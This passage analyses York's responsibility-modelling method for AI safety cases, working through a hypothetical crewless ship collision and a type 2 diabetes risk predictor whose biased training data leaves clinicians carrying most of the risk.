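Porter and colleagues apply the same notation to an invented accident but build the model in a different order. A crewless ship loses contact with its remote operator and switches to autonomous mode. Salt has built up on its poorly maintained cameras, its software fails to classify an approaching vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die in the collision. The analysts start from the collision and draw its causes. They then add everyone's roles, possible legal liability and moral responsibility, in that order.

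The order of analysis affects who gets noticed. An analyst who starts from planned roles, as in the Tempe models, can easily miss a cause that was nobody's job. Herzberg, for example, does not appear in the first diagrams. In the ship case, the remote operator is not to blame for failing to steer, because the connection was down. But when the analysts reach moral responsibility, they ask whether the operator could have raised an alarm with the other crew, and add this as a new occurrence. Starting from causes suits an investigation, but a team working before any accident has only possible causes to start from. The ship example also avoids most of the difficulty of Tempe because its authors could stipulate the facts, including who had a legal duty and which claim succeeded.

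### Hindsight

Both York analyses acknowledge that they rely on prior knowledge of the accident. Investigators had already identified the poor risk analysis and weak monitoring, so the guidewords were not needed to find them. The diagrams organise these findings and add judgements about responsibility, but they cannot show that the method would have exposed the problems in 2017.

Some of the problems were visible before the collision. A team that applied "overloaded" to the driver's role after Uber removed the second person, or "insufficient" to Uber's monitoring of drivers, would have had good reason to stop and think, especially given the record of phone violations. The discarded tracking history would have been harder to find, because it was a detail of software design, and a diagram of who does what would probably have contained nothing more specific than "developing the driving system".

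Hindsight can also distort the moral labels, because a danger seems more foreseeable once it has killed someone. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg would have been clear of the car if she had had time to walk another 2.1 feet. In that case, the driver would have been just as inattentive and Uber's risk analysis just as poor, but no federal investigation would have supplied the guidewords.

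## The diabetes predictor, analysed before use as evidence for a safety case

The second York example is a tool for clinicians who treat type 2 diabetes, which Ryan and colleagues analysed while they were still developing it, rather than after an accident. The tool rates a patient's six-month risk of a particular complication, or of a sudden event such as a heart attack, as high or low. A clinician uses it during a consultation as an independent second opinion. It does not recommend treatments, and the clinician can disregard it, for instance if the patient would prefer a different treatment.

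In the early technical work, Ozturk, Lawton and colleagues (2023) used Connected Bradford, a dataset of 1.4 million patients, to predict which people with type 2 diabetes were at risk of developing high blood pressure (*Predicting Progression of Type 2 Diabetes Using Primary Care Data*). The tool combines several machine-learning models and lists the features that most influenced each prediction, such as body mass index.

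Either kind of error can harm a patient. *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety* (Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues, 2023) describes the possible harms for high blood pressure. After a false "high", a patient may take unnecessary drugs, with side effects from dizziness to dangerous swelling. After a false "low", the condition goes untreated and may lead to a heart attack or stroke. In the seminar slides *The impact of training data shortfalls on diabetes comorbidity predictor*, Philippa Ryan (the paper's Ryan Conmy), Ozturk and colleagues rate the first outcome as severe and the second as catastrophic. The team could not calculate how likely an error was for each patient, so it looked for ways to reduce the risk at every stage.

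### Who is in the model

The development side of the model starts with the clinical staff who kept the patient records later used as training data. They worked at different clinics over many years, and nobody knows who most of them were. Many companies and open-source projects supplied the software tools. The AI developer trained the predictor and has to assure its quality. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) approves safety assessments for medical devices. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) publishes the clinical guidelines that helped the team separate high risk from low.

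The operational side consists of the clinician, the predictor, the patient and the staff who keep the current patient's records. The clinician has the task of running the consultation and a moral duty of care. The patient is included because answering the clinician's questions counts as a role.

One item in the first model, "AI development good practice", had no owner. Ryan and colleagues explained that there was no established guidance for medical devices that use AI, and that the American regulator's guidance was still a draft. In 2025 they assumed that the health regulator had this task, and cited guiding principles that the American, Canadian and British regulators had developed together. This gives the item an owner in the diagram, but in practice the regulator would have to accept the job. Guiding principles also give a developer much less to test against than a detailed standard would.

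### Most of the remedies fall to the clinician

Ryan and colleagues then applied the guidewords to the model and published an extract of seven rows.

| Guideword | Problem | Whose task | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient | The software tools are of unknown quality, and bugs may affect predictions | Software suppliers | Assess the tools for possible faults |
| Insufficient | The training records have gaps and represent some patients poorly | Clinical staff who keep the records | Assess the data and compensate where possible |
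| Insufficient | Predictions are inconsistent and misleading | AI developer | Use the explanations; follow patients' progress to check the tool over time |
| Conflict | A wrong prediction affects the clinician's decision | AI developer | As above, and give priority to clinical expertise |
| Conflict | A correct prediction contradicts the clinician | AI developer | The same as for a wrong prediction |
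| Incorrect | The clinician recommends the wrong treatment under the influence of a wrong prediction | Clinician | Talk to the patient, use the explanations, give priority to clinical expertise |
| Insufficient | The explanation adds little insight | The predictor | Talk to the patient, give priority to clinical expertise |

Only the remedies for faulty tools and poor records address problems before the predictor is used in a consultation. The developer can improve how it processes the data. Somebody also has to assure the software tools, which is difficult because suppliers may not have designed them for safety-critical use or may keep the source code secret. The developer can't find every bug by testing the predictor either, because patient data varies too much.

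The other five remedies depend at least partly on the clinician or the consultation. For inconsistent predictions, this is only implied, because somebody has to read the explanations but the table does not list who would follow patients' progress.

Some of these remedies look weak. The table gives priority to clinical expertise both when the prediction is wrong and when it is correct but the clinician disputes it. In the second case, this means acting on the clinician's mistake, and the clinician cannot know at the time which case it is. Four remedies also rely on the explanations, although these may add little, according to the last row. For example, a feature might influence the result about equally whether the prediction is high or low, or the patient's value might lie close to a boundary in the NICE guidelines.

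The earlier analysis of the training data relied on the consultation even more. Ryan Conmy and colleagues published six rows on body mass index, each listing a discussion with the patient among its remedies. They included the discussion to stress that the clinician has other sources of information. That is fair, and the clinician would talk to the patient anyway. But an ordinary conversation will not reveal an error in the prediction unless something in it makes the clinician suspicious.

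Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the added tasks could overload the clinician and lengthen consultations. They also say that the tool may have increased the clinician's burden of risk, because the clinician has to make up for problems that other people partly introduced. They are concerned that the clinician could become a liability sink. The analysis exposed this danger, but its remedies may make it worse.

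Under the York procedure, a team that gives an actor more work should go through the model again. The guideword "overloaded" fits this case exactly, but the published extract has no row for it. A second pass might have moved some of the work elsewhere. For instance, the developer could follow patients' progress, and the predictor could withhold its answer when too much of a patient's data is missing. In the 2025 preprint, Ryan and colleagues cite a more radical option from Porter and others, who argued earlier that AI should give clinicians information rather than decisions, which would leave the clinician with no verdict of "high" or "low" to overrule.

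### Biased records and a task that nobody had

The 2025 analysis concentrates on bias in the training data, which came from routine care. Ryan Conmy and colleagues started with more than 42,000 rows and cut over 14,000 types of clinical record to 20 features. Each feature was typically missing more than half its values, partly because clinics recorded different things and patients missed appointments.

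Ryan and colleagues later looked at records that documented patients' level of deprivation. Records from less deprived patients outnumbered those from more deprived patients by about 20 to 1. About 15% of values were missing for more deprived patients and about 5% for less deprived patients. The sentence that gives these percentages is ambiguous about which group is which, but the preprint states elsewhere that more deprived patients have more missing values. These figures can't be checked against the 2023 training-data paper, because it has no breakdown by deprivation. Its overall rate of missing data is also far higher, so the two papers' rates probably measure different things.

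The predictor is more likely to be wrong about deprived patients because it has fewer and less complete records of them to learn from. A missed heart attack is equally serious for anyone, so these patients face greater risk. The reasons for the imbalance in the records are unclear. Clinics may test and report differently because of funding, and people in deprived areas may find it harder to get healthcare.

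It is hard to hold the record-keepers responsible, because they kept notes to treat patients and the developer later reused the notes for a different purpose. Collecting data for AI was therefore nobody's job, which Ryan and colleagues identify as a responsibility gap. One missing test result also makes almost no difference to the dataset. Ryan and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher Hindriks calls the problem of insignificant hands, in which each person's contribution is tiny but the total matters. They would still ask clinical staff to explain their record-keeping if the answers could improve it, in the spirit of a just culture.

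To remedy this, they add a new task, "compensation for bias", and assign it to the AI developer, who has the right skills. The developer can fill gaps in the records with estimates, which is called imputation. For the 2023 version, Ryan Conmy and colleagues used bag imputation, in which another machine-learning model predicts the missing values. They note that imputation cannot make up for groups of patients who are missing from the data altogether. Filling a gap can also hide information, since the patient may have missed a test because of illness.

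Imputation seems better suited to the missing values than to the 20-to-1 imbalance, because filling in existing records does not add any patients. It might also introduce bias, because a model that learns mainly from less deprived patients could fill the gaps in more deprived patients' records with values typical of the less deprived.

Ryan and colleagues next suppose that the developer compensates only partly for the bias. The training is then insufficient, the predictor gives the opposite of the right answer, and the clinician chooses the wrong treatment. The developer is morally answerable for the insufficient training, but may have a good justification. If the developer reduced the bias as far as possible and told users about the rest, they were diligent even though the training fell short. A developer who ignored the bias would also be answerable, but would have no justification.

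### Use in a safety case

Ryan and colleagues want a responsibility model to work like a hazard log in a safety case, but for failures of responsibility. For the diabetes predictor, the safety case might include the claim that the developer has reduced bias in the training data as far as is reasonable. The analysed model would show how biased records could lead to the wrong treatment, and that the developer now has the task of compensating. The safety case would include the residual risk that predictions remain less reliable for deprived patients. A regulator can then decide whether to approve the tool on those terms, and a clinician can decide how far to rely on it. The team can update the responsibility model once the tool is in use.

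A diagram can show that a task has an owner, but not that the owner did it well. To judge that, a reviewer would need test results broken down by deprivation, which would be hard to obtain because deprived patients are poorly represented in the test data as well as the training data. The residual risk is therefore most uncertain for deprived patients, who also bear most of it.

A responsibility model also inherits the weaknesses of safety cases in general. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues concede in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that organisations adopt safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. They add that a safety case can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, as a review found after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Adding responsibility diagrams could easily become a bureaucratic exercise too.

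### Whether a record of diligence protects the clinician

The York argument that careful records help defend people against blame is stronger for the developer than for the clinician. A developer can assess the data, compensate for bias and document this work before the tool is in use, but a clinician has to be careful in every consultation, and a responsibility model drawn up beforehand cannot show whether they were.

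Ryan and colleagues are more hopeful. They say clinicians can learn from the model what risk they bear and why, so that they can question predictions for deprived patients and justify disagreeing with them. This helps a clinician who overrules the predictor, but it may hurt one who accepts a wrong prediction for a deprived patient, because the safety case contained a warning. The same warning helps the developer, who can cite it as evidence of openness.

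The difficulty of proving causation also favours the developer. Ryan and colleagues accept that nobody can establish an unequivocal causal link between flawed training data and poor predictions, because machine learning is a black box. Investigators might therefore struggle to connect the developer's shortfall to one patient's injury. They would not have this difficulty with the clinician, who chose the treatment. The preprint describes the clinician as answerable for the wrong decision, potentially liable in a civil claim, and in effect a liability sink.

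Neither paper discusses a role for the hospital or practice that adopts the tool and sets the length of appointments, although an NHS trust owes its own duty to patients. Adding this role to the model would probably protect the clinician more than another warning would. If five remedies depend on what happens in a consultation, somebody should have the task of ensuring there is time for them.

### How far the method has been tested

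The evidence that the method works is thin. In 2023 Ryan and colleagues said that they still needed to show that it had helped to find and reduce real safety problems, though they thought expert and peer review had done this "to a certain degree". In the revised version, which they deposited as a preprint on 10 November 2025, they report positive initial feedback from experts and say that a formal study with safety practitioners, or a trial on a real safety case, would be valuable. At that point the evidence consisted of expert comment and two examples that the method's inventors had worked through themselves.

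The diabetes example is a better test than Tempe, though not a clean one, because the team already knew about the problems with the training data. Ryan Conmy and colleagues had found them with ordinary HAZOP guidewords. The responsibility analysis added that someone had to check the software tools, that nobody was responsible for good practice and that the clinician was accumulating work. This is a real gain, since in the earlier analysis Ryan Conmy and colleagues had prescribed a discussion with the patient six times without commenting on the clinician's workload.

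Ryan and colleagues suggest returning to the diabetes model if the tool is ever involved in an accident, to see whether they had foreseen the relevant problems. They point out that seeking out such a test would be unethical.

The method also does not measure how much each failure contributes to a harm, so a rare software bug and a widespread gap in the records can look equally important. Ryan and colleagues restrict it to AI designed for a specific task, and exclude systems in which a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT makes the main decisions. They accept that developers may use such models to write code or review safety data, and that problems such as many hands may arise there too. The exclusion matters because the maker of a general-purpose model may never have considered diabetes, which would make it much less obvious who should compensate for bias in a diabetes tool.

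### The planned responsibility assurance case

According to the University of York's *Assuring Responsibility for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (AR-TAS)*, the primary output of the project behind the method would be something larger, a "responsibility assurance case". A system's makers would use it to argue, with evidence, that they had traced and allocated responsibility well enough and had left nothing out.

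Neither version of the method contains such an argument. The diagrams could serve as evidence in one, but somebody would still have to argue that they are sufficient and complete. Completeness looks especially difficult to argue, because Ryan and colleagues consider it infeasible to document every decision that affects safety. In 2023 they planned to develop a safety-case framework that incorporated the models, but the 2025 preprint does not list one as future work.

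*A principles-based ethics assurance argument pattern for AI and autonomous systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2024; first online 2023) presents York's template for arguing that an AI system is ethically acceptable. The template is based on justice, doing good, avoiding unjustified harm and respect for human autonomy, with transparency in support. Porter and colleagues leave out responsibility because it is complex and requires distinct methods, particularly from law, but they envisage a separate responsibility argument that could eventually connect to theirs. The template would still be useful for the diabetes predictor, because its justice section covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether the system entrenches existing inequalities.

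The BIG Argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") does not include responsibility models either, although Ryan, McDermid and Habli co-wrote it. Habli and colleagues combine the ethics template with York's existing methods for assuring whole systems and machine-learning components. They also include a section for general-purpose models, which the responsibility method excludes. They stress "traceability for accountability", but they mainly trace technical links from a possible harm, through safety requirements, to the training and testing data. A responsibility model could add the people and organisations at each step.

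The York analysis could also test an assumption in such a safety case. Habli and colleagues treat human oversight as a way to control risk in decision-support tools, and warn that weak oversight may reduce confidence in the whole case. For the diabetes predictor, that oversight comes from a clinician the York analysis has already identified as potentially overloaded.
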